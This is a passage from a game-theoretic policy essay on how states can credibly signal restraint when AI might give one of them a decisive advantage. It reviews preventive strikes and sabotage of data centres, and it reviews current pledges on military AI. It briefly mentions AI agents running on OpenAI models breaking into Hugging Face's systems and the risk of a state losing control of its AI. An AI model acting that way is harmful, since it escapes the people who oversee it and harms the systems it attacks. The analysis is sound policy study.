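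Tied hands and reducible costs differ when B attacks. A has already paid a reducible cost by then, and in Patell and Guest's payoffs A loses that money as well as suffering the war. Suppose B would attack with probability q if A posted a bond of 60, and would certainly attack if A did not. A's expected loss is 70q with the bond and 10 without it, so the bond is worthwhile only if q is below one in seven. A tied-hands pledge is worth making whenever it lowers the risk of attack at all. The bond's terms could return it to A if B attacked first, though the two sides might then dispute who had started the war.

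Tied hands work only if somebody is willing and able to punish A later, which becomes less likely as power shifts towards A. Reducible costs avoid this problem because a stake that A has already handed over does not depend on A's voters caring about a broken promise or on other governments keeping their leverage. Patell and Guest therefore regard reducible costs as among the more promising signals, but concede that even large stakes may be too small to outweigh a decisive advantage.

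### When tied hands also reveal the type

In the basic game, tied hands never separate the types, because an aggressive A can always post the bond and later hold back. This gives it a payoff of 0, which is better than the war it would face without the bond.

Patell and Guest get separation by adding a fear that only the aggressive type has. If it leaves its advantage unused, B may develop the same technology and catch up. Let r be what this prospect costs an aggressive A. Tied hands then separate the types if two conditions hold:

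r ≥ c and m ≥ V_D + c

Under the first condition, an aggressive A does at least as well by going to war now as by leaving its advantage unused. Under the second, it does at least as well by going to war now as by posting the bond, exploiting the advantage and paying the penalty. If r is 20, for example, a bond of 65 satisfies both conditions. An aggressive A that posted this bond would lose 20 by holding back or 15 by exploiting its advantage, so it prefers to post nothing and lose 10 in a war. A restrained A posts the bond and gets peace.

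B learns A's type in this equilibrium only because an aggressive A lets itself be attacked. If B initially believes there is a 40 per cent chance that A is restrained, the chance of war is 60 per cent, at an expected cost to B of 6. In the basic game, with a bond of 60, B never learns A's type and never fights. Like the declining state in Powell's model, the aggressive A here would rather fight now than let its rival gain on it, which is unusual because A is about to become dominant.

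If r is smaller than c, the types still pool. But an aggressive A now has a second reason to exploit its advantage, so the bond must rise to at least V_D + r, which is 55 when r is 5.

### Sunk and installment costs

Suppose A has paid a sunk cost of 60. An aggressive A then ends up at −10 if it exploits its advantage and at −60 if it holds back. Exploiting is better by 50, the same as if A had paid nothing. A sunk cost can therefore protect B only by revealing A's type.

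A sunk cost can't separate the two types in this game. A restrained A would pay up to 10 to avoid a war, which is what the war would cost it. An aggressive A would pay up to 60, because avoiding the war saves it the same 10 and lets it gain another 50. An aggressive A would therefore match any payment a restrained A is willing to make, and only an aggressive A would pay more than 10. In general, separation would require m to be at most c and also at least V_D + c, which is impossible as long as V_D is positive. Adding the fear that B will catch up makes no difference, because an aggressive A that has paid a sunk cost goes on to exploit its advantage and never faces that risk.

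The same argument rules out separation by installment costs, which A also pays whether or not it exploits its advantage.

Installments are even less helpful if A can stop paying them once it is dominant. Suppose A still owes 15 when it gains its advantage, and exploiting that advantage would cancel the debt. An aggressive A would then get 50 by exploiting and −15 by holding back, a difference of 65, so the installments have added to its incentive to exploit. Even a restrained A would now save 15 by exploiting. Quek saw a need for something to keep a state paying, and that need is greater here than in his examples.

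Sunk costs work better as signals in the models of threats that Patell and Guest started from. If a disputed province is worth 30 to a resolved state and 10 to an unresolved one, the resolved state can prove its resolve by spending 15, since the unresolved state would lose by doing the same even if its rival gave way. In these models, the state that wants its rival to recognise its type has more to gain, whereas with restraint the impostor does.

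The two classic signals, sinking costs and tying hands, also rank differently for restraint than for threats. Slantchev, like Fearon, finds that sinking costs is the safer way to make a threat, because fewer states escalate and war is less likely than when leaders tie their hands. In Patell and Guest's basic restraint game, however, sunk costs prevent no wars, while a large enough tied-hands cost prevents them all. Slantchev also thinks that for threats, lacking a credible commitment is a bigger problem than being unable to communicate one, and the restraint game gives even stronger grounds for that view.

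### Does an aggressive state always gain more from peace?

The result on sunk costs assumes that an aggressive A gains more than a restrained A from avoiding war and that the signal costs both types the same, but neither assumption has to be true.

A restrained state might suffer more from a war than an aggressive one, perhaps because it cares more about the lives and trade that war would destroy. But if an aggressive A would lose 10 from war and gain 50 from exploitation, a restrained A would have to lose at least 60 from war before a sunk cost could separate the two types, and a sixfold difference seems unlikely.

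Doubt about whether A will become dominant is a more serious problem for the first assumption. Suppose A has only a 20 per cent chance of getting its advantage, and that otherwise B catches up, which costs an aggressive A 20. Waiting is then worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 20 = −6 for it. War would cost it 10, so it would accept a sunk cost of at most 4 to avoid one, while a restrained A would still accept up to 10. Any sunk cost between 4 and 10 separates the types. B would attack a state it knew to be aggressive, because a 20 per cent chance of losing 100 is worse than a certain loss of 10. Patell and Guest's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the advantage is certain. But the separation again relies on an aggressive state that would rather be attacked now than risk being overtaken.

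The second assumption looks weaker. Little notes in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* that costly signals are supposed to be easier for some types to send than for others, an idea Quek traces to the economist Michael Spence. Patell and Guest's game leaves out this difference by giving both types the same m.

Suppose instead that a sunk signal costs an aggressive A more than a restrained A. The signal separates the types if it costs a restrained A at most c and an aggressive A at least V_D + c, here 10 and 60. It must therefore cost an aggressive A at least 1 + V_D/c times as much, which is six times in this case. If V_D, the gain from exploitation, rises from 50 to 200, the signal must cost an aggressive A at least 21 times as much.

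Few signals could meet the higher standard, but some might meet the lower one. Freeing the press, for instance, could drive a government that depends on censorship from power. Scrapping weapons, by contrast, hurts an aggressive state more mainly by reducing what it could seize. If the cuts lower V_D from 50 to 20, an aggressive A will still make them because it can still gain by waiting, but a bond of 20 is now enough to hold it back.

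B also does not need full separation. If B starts out 80 per cent sure that A is restrained, seeing A scrap weapons as in the first section's example would make it about 92 per cent sure, just above the 90 per cent it needs to hold off.

Whether this kind of evidence survives a power shift depends on whether A saw the shift coming. Suppose a signal would have cost an aggressive A 70 when everyone expected V_D to be 50, and an unexpected invention later raises V_D to 200. The signal is still good evidence, because an aggressive A would not have given up 70 for an expected gain of 50. If A already knew about the invention, an aggressive A would have accepted the loss of 70 for a chance to gain 200. A bond of 60 stops working in either case, because it is smaller than the new gain.

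### Checking the type-shift result

In their last appendix, Patell and Guest let a restrained A turn aggressive, with probability p, after it has sent its signal and before its advantage arrives. B expects to lose p × V_B if it waits and c if it attacks. It therefore holds off only if

p ≤ c/V_B

With c at 10 and V_B at 100, B can tolerate a chance of up to 10 per cent that A will turn aggressive.

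Patell and Guest apply this condition to the pooling equilibrium with tied hands, where it doesn't fit. There, m is at least V_D, so the bond already deters an aggressive A. With a bond of 60 and a gain of 50, a restrained A that turns aggressive will keep its word like any other aggressive A, so B is safe whether p is 1 per cent or 100 per cent. The calculation also assumes B is certain that A was restrained when it sent the signal, but in a pooling equilibrium both types send it, so B's belief is still π.

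The condition holds in part of the separating equilibrium. With r at 20 and a bond of 65, only a restrained A posts the bond, so B can be certain of A's type. If A later turns aggressive, it will lose 15 by exploiting its advantage and 20 by holding back, so it will exploit, and B therefore faces a probability p of losing 100. A bond of 70 or more would remove this danger too.

It is probably more common for a bond to be too small to hold back an aggressive state at all, such as 40 against a gain of 50. Patell and Guest do not work out this case, but the condition for it follows from their payoffs. Both types post the bond, and B will be exploited if A was aggressive all along or if it was restrained and then turned aggressive. B therefore holds off only if

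[(1 − π) + πp] × V_B ≤ c

Suppose B is initially 95 per cent sure that A is restrained. If p is 0.05, B's expected loss from waiting is (0.05 + 0.0475) × 100 = 9.75, just under the 10 it would lose in a war. If p is 0.06, the expected loss is 10.7 and B attacks. The original condition allows p to reach 0.10 because it leaves out the chance that A was aggressive from the start.

| B's initial trust (π) | Largest chance of turning aggressive that B will tolerate (p) |
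|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 5.3% |
| 0.92 | 2.2% |
| 0.90 | 0% |

If B is less than 90 per cent confident that A is not aggressive, it attacks even if A's type can never change. These limits assume that an aggressive A never reforms. If an aggressive A had a 20 per cent chance of reforming, and B started out 95 per cent confident, B could tolerate a chance of about 6.3 per cent (p) that a non-aggressive A becomes aggressive.

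Growth in A's power can eliminate this tolerance even if A is no more likely to turn aggressive. If a stronger A could do twice as much damage, V_B would be 200, and a B that was 95 per cent sure of A could not accept any risk of a change. A more destructive war increases B's tolerance. With V_B back at 100 and c at 50, the same B would hold off unless p was above about 47 per cent.

A type shift can also defeat a bond that was large enough to deter the aggressive governments B had in mind. Suppose the bond is still 60, but a new government would gain 80 from exploitation. The bond deters every other government, so B's initial trust no longer matters. B's decision depends only on how likely a government this ambitious is to be in power when the advantage arrives, and B holds off if that chance is no more than c/V_B, or 10 per cent. If B thinks there is a 15 per cent chance of a government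 that would gain more than 60, and an 8 per cent chance of one that would gain more than 100, a bond of 60 is too small and a bond of 100 is enough. A sender should therefore consider its possible successors when choosing its bond, although it does not have to deter the most extreme of them.

The penalty may also shrink when the government changes, since voters may not hold a new leader to an old promise. Assets that a third party holds abroad are worth the same to the country whoever governs it, though a new leader may care less about losing them. Patell and Guest are therefore right in their broader conclusion that costs chosen today may not bind whoever is in power when the advantage arrives, though their formal example doesn't demonstrate it.

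Costs borne in installments can reveal a shift in type, which a single cost can't, because each new government has to decide whether to keep bearing them. If the installments were much more costly for aggressive governments than for restrained ones, a government that turned aggressive would stop, and B would be warned before the advantage arrived. If they were equally costly for both types, an aggressive government would continue them and wait for the advantage.

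| Kind of cost | If A becomes more powerful | If A's aims change |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Works only while the penalty is at least the new gain, and the penalty may shrink as others lose leverage | Works if the penalty still applies to the new government and is at least what it would gain |
| Reducible | Works only while the stake is at least the new gain, but needs nobody to impose a penalty later | Works if the new government values the stake at least as much as what it would gain |
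| Sunk | Never restrains A; any evidence about its type survives only growth that A did not foresee | Any evidence loses value as governments or their aims change |
| Installment | Does not restrain A, and may tempt it to break free if dominance would end the payments | Can give fresh evidence with each payment, but only if paying costs aggressive governments much more |

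## Why a fast AI transition would strain earlier signals

Patell and Guest define powerful AI as systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. They expect it to worsen both the power shift problem and the type shift problem. One state may obtain powerful AI well before its rivals, and that lead may give it a decisive strategic advantage. The gains from using that advantage would far exceed any penalty fixed beforehand, and the state's leaders would hold power that nobody has experienced. Rivals that foresee this may attack first.

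Critics dispute every step of this argument, but Patell and Guest point out that a government that believes it may be tempted to attack even if a decisive advantage is technically impossible.

### How one state might pull ahead

The usual explanation for a large lead is that AI will speed up AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Ten thousand copies would do roughly the work of a million researchers. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

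A small head start could then become a large one. If a state reached this point six months before its rival, it would make five years' worth of ordinary progress before the rival began to speed up.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this possibility seriously but report several reasons to doubt it. Sceptics, including Fearon, point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change much, so a five-year lead in software might be a much smaller lead in working weapons. Others think that spies would soon steal whatever gave a state its advantage. It is also unclear which state would lead. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but they see no guarantee that the United States would win if a race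 began.

### From a lead to a decisive advantage

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, name two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Military capability has to jump suddenly, because other states could keep up with a gradual improvement or interfere with it. The new capability also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, since no state can fully dominate a rival that can still destroy its cities. They assume both conditions hold, without arguing for them, to show that the case for racing to superintelligence fails even on its own assumptions.

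Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI might defeat nuclear deterrence by revealing where submarines are hiding, tracking mobile missile launchers, or making a missile defence good enough to stop any retaliation. They call the result a strategic monopoly. They also describe a lesser advantage, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could, for example, destroy a rival's critical infrastructure with a cyberweapon while the rival's nuclear forces stayed intact.

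In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection published by the research organisation RAND in September 2025, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree with one another about whether such AI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, one of the contributors, thinks nuclear states could protect their forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

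Even if an attacker destroyed 99 per cent of a rival's 300 warheads, the three that survived could kill millions of people. Patell and Guest say that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold before a state could safely ignore retaliation. They cite the RAND collection and an August 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article by Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani.

This is a strong objection to the idea of a strategic monopoly, but a state can achieve subnuclear dominance without defeating nuclear deterrence. A state that could shut down a rival's power grid at will could break a promise of restraint, and the rival might hesitate to answer with nuclear weapons because that would invite its own destruction.

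### What a large advantage does to old promises

Suppose a state stakes assets worth 2 per cent of its annual output on a promise. If its economy grows by 2 per cent a year, the stake is still worth about 1.6 per cent of output ten years later. If AI raised growth to 30 per cent a year, the stake would be worth only about 0.15 per cent, though no large economy has ever grown that fast for a decade.

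The gain from breaking the promise may also be smaller than the argument assumes. *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, illustrates this with invented payoffs. If two great powers cooperate, each gets 95. If one dominates, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. The winner gets little more than it would from cooperating because advanced AI could make both countries enormously rich anyway. With these numbers, a penalty of 5 would be enough to deter the stronger state.

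Drexler concedes that his figures count material welfare and may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an adversary or reclaiming sacred land. This is a large concession, because the governments that rivals fear most are usually those that want such things. The weaker state would also still have 195 at stake, so it would want to be very sure the penalty was large enough.

Leaders with unprecedented power might also change their aims, or escape the people who used to constrain them. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give whoever controlled it so much domestic power that democratic checks and balances would probably not survive. Voters and legislators might then lose the means to punish a broken promise at about the same time as foreign governments did.

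The nearest precedent is more encouraging. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it neither attacked the Soviet Union nor ceased to be a democracy. But it had few bombs at first, and using them would not have guaranteed a quick victory, so it had less reason to attack than a leader who could win at almost no risk would have.

A state that kept its promise could still endanger its rivals by losing control of its AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to fear this as well as deliberate domination. In Patell and Guest's game, State B loses 10 from a war and 100 from exploitation. Suppose B thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that State A will lose control, and that this would be as bad for B as exploitation. B then expects to lose 15 by waiting, so it attacks even if it is certain that A is restrained. No signal about A's intentions can remove this danger,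 although evidence that A is developing AI carefully might reduce B's fear.

### Would rivals really strike first?

Powell's argument implies that a large enough shift in power can make war rational for a declining state. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is with AI. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme and Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at the other. Burdette's group published its assessment, "Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't", in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2025.

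Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to begin with sabotage. Hackers or bribed insiders could quietly spoil the training of a new model. If that failed, a rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the building. They argue that moving data centres underground would offer little protection, because construction could take three to five times as long and would itself be open to sabotage. They think the threat of such attacks will deter states from seeking a strategic monopoly, and they call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

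Katzke and Futerman worry more about escalation. A rival might judge, perhaps wrongly, that a limited attack could destroy enough American data centres and chip factories, and that the war would stay limited.

Rendall and colleagues give three reasons why a rival might not attack. Policymakers have never dealt with superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to eliminate the other side's programme. And it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They still don't rule out an attack, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be especially likely if it became evident that a rival's leading systems were improving explosively.

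Governments have at least considered such attacks. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that American officials seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They didn't do it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

A preventive war over AI would therefore require a rival to become convinced that a decisive advantage was coming while it could still act. The time to act may be short if capability jumps as suddenly as Katzke and Futerman's first condition requires. That makes war less likely, but a government that did become convinced before it was too late would have little time to check whether it was right.

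In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute much of the danger to the expectation that whoever develops AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attacker would have less to gain. For example, if an attack had only an even chance of ending A's programme, it would remove only half the loss B expected from waiting.

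Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend nearly the opposite. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, because even rumours of fortification could convince rivals that a bid for dominance had begun. Resilience makes an attack less useful but may also make it seem more urgent. Neither proposal has had a real test.

### How uncertainty helps the sender

In Patell and Guest's game, A is certain to gain its advantage. They point out that in reality, rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use such an advantage against them.

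Let q be the chance that the advantage arrives, and s the chance that A exploits it if it does. B expects to lose q × s × V_B by waiting, so it attacks only if

q × s × V_B > c

If V_B is 100 and c is 10, peace holds only if the product of q and s is at most 0.1.

| Chance that the advantage arrives (q) | Largest chance of exploitation that B will tolerate (s) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
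| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 or less | 1.00 |

If B is certain that A will gain the advantage, A has to convince B that the chance A would exploit it is no more than 10 per cent. If B thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance of the advantage, it will hold off even if it sees a 50 per cent chance that A would exploit it. If the chance of the advantage, q, is 10 per cent or less, B has no reason to attack even a state it knows to be aggressive.

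Several moderate doubts can combine into a low q. If B sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that A would be the one to get it, q is 0.2. Rivals may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case, Patell and Guest note, A's promise would have to last only until then.

But B acts on its estimate of q, which can change overnight. Suppose s is 0.3. If B puts q at 0.2, it expects to lose 6 by waiting and does not attack. If a demonstration of A's technology raises that estimate to 0.5, B expects to lose 15 and attacks, although A has done nothing to suggest that it will break its promise. A promise that was good enough for an uncertain rival can therefore fail just because the rival has become better informed.

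### What speed adds

The formula assumes B must attack now or never, but B may be able to wait for better evidence. Suppose q is 0.5 and s is 0.3, so B expects to lose 15 if it never attacks and 10 if it attacks now. If B could wait until it knew whether the advantage was coming, and still attack in time, it would need to fight in only half of cases. Its expected loss would be 5, so it would wait.

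A fast transition could remove this option. Let h be the chance that B gets its warning in time. Its expected loss from waiting is then

0.5 × [10h + 30(1 − h)] = 15 − 10h

B waits only if h, the chance of a timely warning, is at least one half. If AI progress is fast enough to push h below one half, B attacks now, even though its estimates of q and s have not changed.

Fast AI progress also shortens the useful life of a state's promise. A promise becomes outdated as capabilities change, and the number of years since the state made it is a poor guide to how much they have changed.

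That distance is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. What developers put in is easier to measure. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade. The table compares this rate, and their hypothetical tenfold speed-up, with the length of some arms negotiations and of a presidential term.

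| Period | Approximate length | Growth in investment if it doubles every year | Ordinary AI development that would fit into it at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START talks between the United States and Russia, 2009–10 | 1 year | 2 times | 10 years |
| First US–Soviet strategic arms talks (SALT I), 1969–72 | 2.5 years | 6 times | 25 years |
| One American presidential term | 4 years | 16 times | 40 years |
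| Talks leading to the INF Treaty, 1981–87 | 6 years | 64 times | 60 years |

At either rate, the technology would be very different by the end of a negotiation as long as the one that produced the INF Treaty. Governments can move much faster when they want to, as they did with New START. But AI negotiators would have less to build on than the New START negotiators, who had earlier treaties and decades of experience in counting missiles.

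These figures do not measure military power. Spending can double without doubling what a system can do, and spending may not keep doubling. Hendrycks and his co-authors report a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to create a model and its scores on standard tests. But to turn a better model into military power, an army also has to build weapons around it, train people to use them and overcome the enemy's countermeasures, and none of this necessarily speeds up at the same rate.

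A fast transition leaves less time for governments to change, so in one respect it makes promises more likely to hold than a slow one does. At the earlier rate of a 10 per cent chance of turning aggressive per four-year term, a restrained state whose advantage takes twenty years to arrive has about a 59 per cent chance of staying restrained throughout. If the advantage arrives within one term, the chance is 90 per cent, and the people who made the promise may still be in office. Speed therefore worsens the power shift problem but can ease the part of the type shift problem that comes from elections and successions. It does not prevent new power from changing leaders' aims.

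### Why secrecy can cut either way

A state making rapid progress has a reason to hide it, since rivals that don't know an advantage is coming won't attack to prevent it. But if a state is making little progress, secrecy may make rivals fear an advantage that isn't coming.

Suppose again that s is 0.3, and that A reveals nothing about its progress, so B has to guess q. If B guesses 0.3, it expects to lose 9 by waiting and does not attack. Secrecy then protects A if its real chance of a decisive advantage is 0.8, because B would expect to lose 24 if it knew. If B guesses 0.4, it expects to lose 12 and attacks. If A's real chance is only 0.1, A would have been much safer telling B the truth, since B would then have expected to lose only 3.

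States with little to hide thus have a reason to open their laboratories if they can do so convincingly. Once some of them do, rivals will become more suspicious of those that don't, and secrecy will protect a state less. Katzke and Futerman also think a project to build superintelligence would probably be too large to conceal.

Secrecy, like rapid progress, reduces the chance of a timely warning, which makes waiting more dangerous for B. It also makes defensive preparations harder to recognise. Drexler argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that when neither side can calculate the balance of power, building up forces for deterrence looks the same as trying to gain superiority. He adds that uncertainty is sometimes stabilising, so a state may do best to choose carefully what it reveals.

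Even an attempt to reassure rivals can reveal too much. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could allow more oversight of its Special Access Programs, the security arrangements for its most sensitive military projects. But they warn that rivals might infer from new rules for AI-derived weapons that such weapons were coming. In the formula, the gesture would lower s and raise q. If s fell from 0.3 to 0.2 but q rose from 0.3 to 0.6, B's expected loss from waiting would rise from 9 to 12, and B would attack because of the gesture meant to reassure it.

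### Whose restraint counts when companies build the systems

In the United States, private companies seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI, but the government would have to promise other states restraint. Patell and Guest give three reasons why this division matters less than it might seem. The government can buy what the companies make, and in 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. The government may also become more closely involved with the companies. Finally, rivals may believe the government and the companies are closely linked even if they aren't.

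Some evidence supports the third reason. Patell and Guest cite 2025 research by W. Xiao of Columbia University on how Chinese military researchers viewed DeepMind, the Google-owned company whose AlphaGo system became superhuman at the board game Go. Xiao found that these researchers consistently connected DeepMind's capabilities with American state power and treated private firms' capabilities as an extension of the state's.

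This finding concerns researchers, whose views may differ from those of the leaders who would decide on war. Researchers who wanted support for their own work may also have had reason to stress a foreign threat. Still, leaders who know little about AI have to learn about it from someone, and military researchers are a likely source.

If rivals see companies this way, a chief executive can undermine a government's reassurances. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman, who quote him, think such statements give China and Russia clear reasons to fear for their security. An American diplomat could reply that Amodei doesn't speak for the government, but a rival that regards his company as part of the American state may not believe it.

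The government may also be unable to keep a promise on the companies' behalf. Suppose B thinks the American government and three leading companies each have a 3 per cent chance of using a decisive advantage against it or letting someone else do so. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the four does this is about 11.5 per cent. That is more than the 10 per cent B can tolerate when it is certain the advantage is coming, even though B could tolerate the risk from any one of them alone.

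## How pledges of restraint about AI have fared so far

No government appears to have promised its rivals that it won't use advanced AI to dominate them. Governments and companies have made narrower pledges, mostly about keeping people in charge of weapons or developing AI carefully. Five of these pledges are documented well enough to compare.

| Pledge | Made to | What breaking it would cost | Status in early December 2026 |
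|---|---|---|---|
| Google's promise not to build AI for weapons, June 2018 | Its employees and the public | Protests by staff, some loss of reputation | Removed in February 2025 |
| US-led declaration on military AI, February 2023 | Other governments | Embarrassment | Not renounced, but the United States has declined to sign a later text |
| Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind, September 2023 | The public | Some loss of reputation with staff and customers | Dropped in February 2026 |
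| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Each other | Embarrassment | Not renounced |
| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | Each other | Embarrassment, perhaps a setback in trade talks | Unclear whether the November round took place |

Two of the five pledges have been abandoned, but five cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. Even if they were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 5 to 85 per cent. They also aren't a random sample, because abandoning a pledge helps make it well known.

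### What CSET hoped for in 2023

In October 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, a study of costly signals about AI by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. They hoped such signals would help competing powers avoid misreading each other, and they sorted them into Quek's four kinds of cost. Public policy statements and votes in international bodies would tie hands. Test facilities would be sunk costs, and long-running checks on AI systems or on the use of chips in data centres would be installment costs. Reducible costs would include investment in interpretable models.

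CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* is cautious about companies, which may weigh costs differently from governments, but it suggests that governments and companies could send a powerful signal by acting together.

The three state pledges in the table barely qualify as costly signals. All three are public, hand-tying commitments, but nobody attached a penalty for breaking them. None includes the more demanding signals on CSET's list, such as continuous verification.

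### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States had already adopted a similar policy for itself in 2022, so the new development was China's agreement.

If either government broke the Lima agreement, the other might never find out, because states keep their nuclear command systems extremely secret. The agreement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a broader text, which called for human control over every action critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. Under the Lima agreement, an AI system could still warn a president of incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes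 to respond might have little choice but to believe the warning.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, but he doesn't seem to have disowned the Lima statement. He met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

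The agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in control of military AI would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but its terms are less clear. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to make sure AI "remains under human control". A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how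 the agreement would work.

The Lima statement has outlasted a change of president, but this is weak evidence that type shifts matter less than theorists fear. The statement forbids little that either government wants to do, much like the limits Germany accepted in 1990, and it has probably survived mainly for that reason. Few leaders would want to let a machine make a decision that could destroy their own country. Neither a power shift nor a type shift has really tested the pledge.

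### The declaration on military AI

In February 2023 the US State Department launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It lists good practices, such as testing systems thoroughly and being able to switch them off, but has no legal force and no inspectors. The first version included a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons, but the revised version that other governments endorsed that November left it out. Nearly 60 states had joined by the end of 2024, but not China or Russia.

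The United States launched the declaration at the first of a series of international summits on military AI, which produced texts of their own.

| Summit | Support for its text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present | No | No |

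The three texts differ, so a government that signed one and declined the next has not broken its word. But the American refusal in 2026 suggests that the United States has become less interested in making such pledges. A type shift best explains this change, since the Biden administration had led the effort, whereas Trump, VOA reports, says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

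A type shift explains less about the other governments. Reuters reported from A Coruña that tension between the United States and Europe had made some of them reluctant to sign anything. The Dutch defence minister described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries go ahead. China changed its position between 2023 and 2024 under the same leader, and the more demanding nuclear language in the Seoul text may be enough to explain the change.

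### The US–China dialogue

Chinese and American officials discussed AI in September 2026 during a round of trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular exchange on risks and benefits. The White House said this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue is a promise to talk and falls far short of a promise of restraint, though it could produce one.

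The incident channel would be useful if AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's systems, as agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's in July. Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was an accident. But the parties have not yet explained what counts as an incident or who would answer the call, as an investor points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The consultant Paul Triolo adds in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents.

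Both sides said they wanted the November round to deal with such details. Bessent expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, wanted the talks to settle which incidents each side must report, how fast, and what should happen if one side fails to report. A rule on failures to report would be the first real penalty in any of the state pledges described here.

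The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that China and the United States had confirmed a meeting of their AI dialogue for 27 November. At the start of December, there was no clear public confirmation that it had taken place. The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but a conversation between presidents can't cover the detailed work that the dialogue was set up to do.

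Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those it could rent in other countries. China threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi relied heavily on their personal relationship, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". A promise that rests on two particular people is highly exposed to a type shift, and Trump has only two years left in office.

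Two months is too short a time to show whether either kind of shift will end the dialogue, and experts disagree about how the balance of power affects it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in an American lead makes him more willing to talk. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both are right, the talks depend on Washington feeling safely ahead, and a Chinese breakthrough could endanger them.

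### Google's promise not to build weapons

The next two pledges come from companies, so they are weak evidence about states. A company that breaks a voluntary promise faces criticism and perhaps some resignations, but neither it nor its rivals have to fear a military attack from the other. Company pledges do show how promises fare when competition is intense and nobody outside can enforce them, conditions that states may also face.

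In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. That June Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. The company said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

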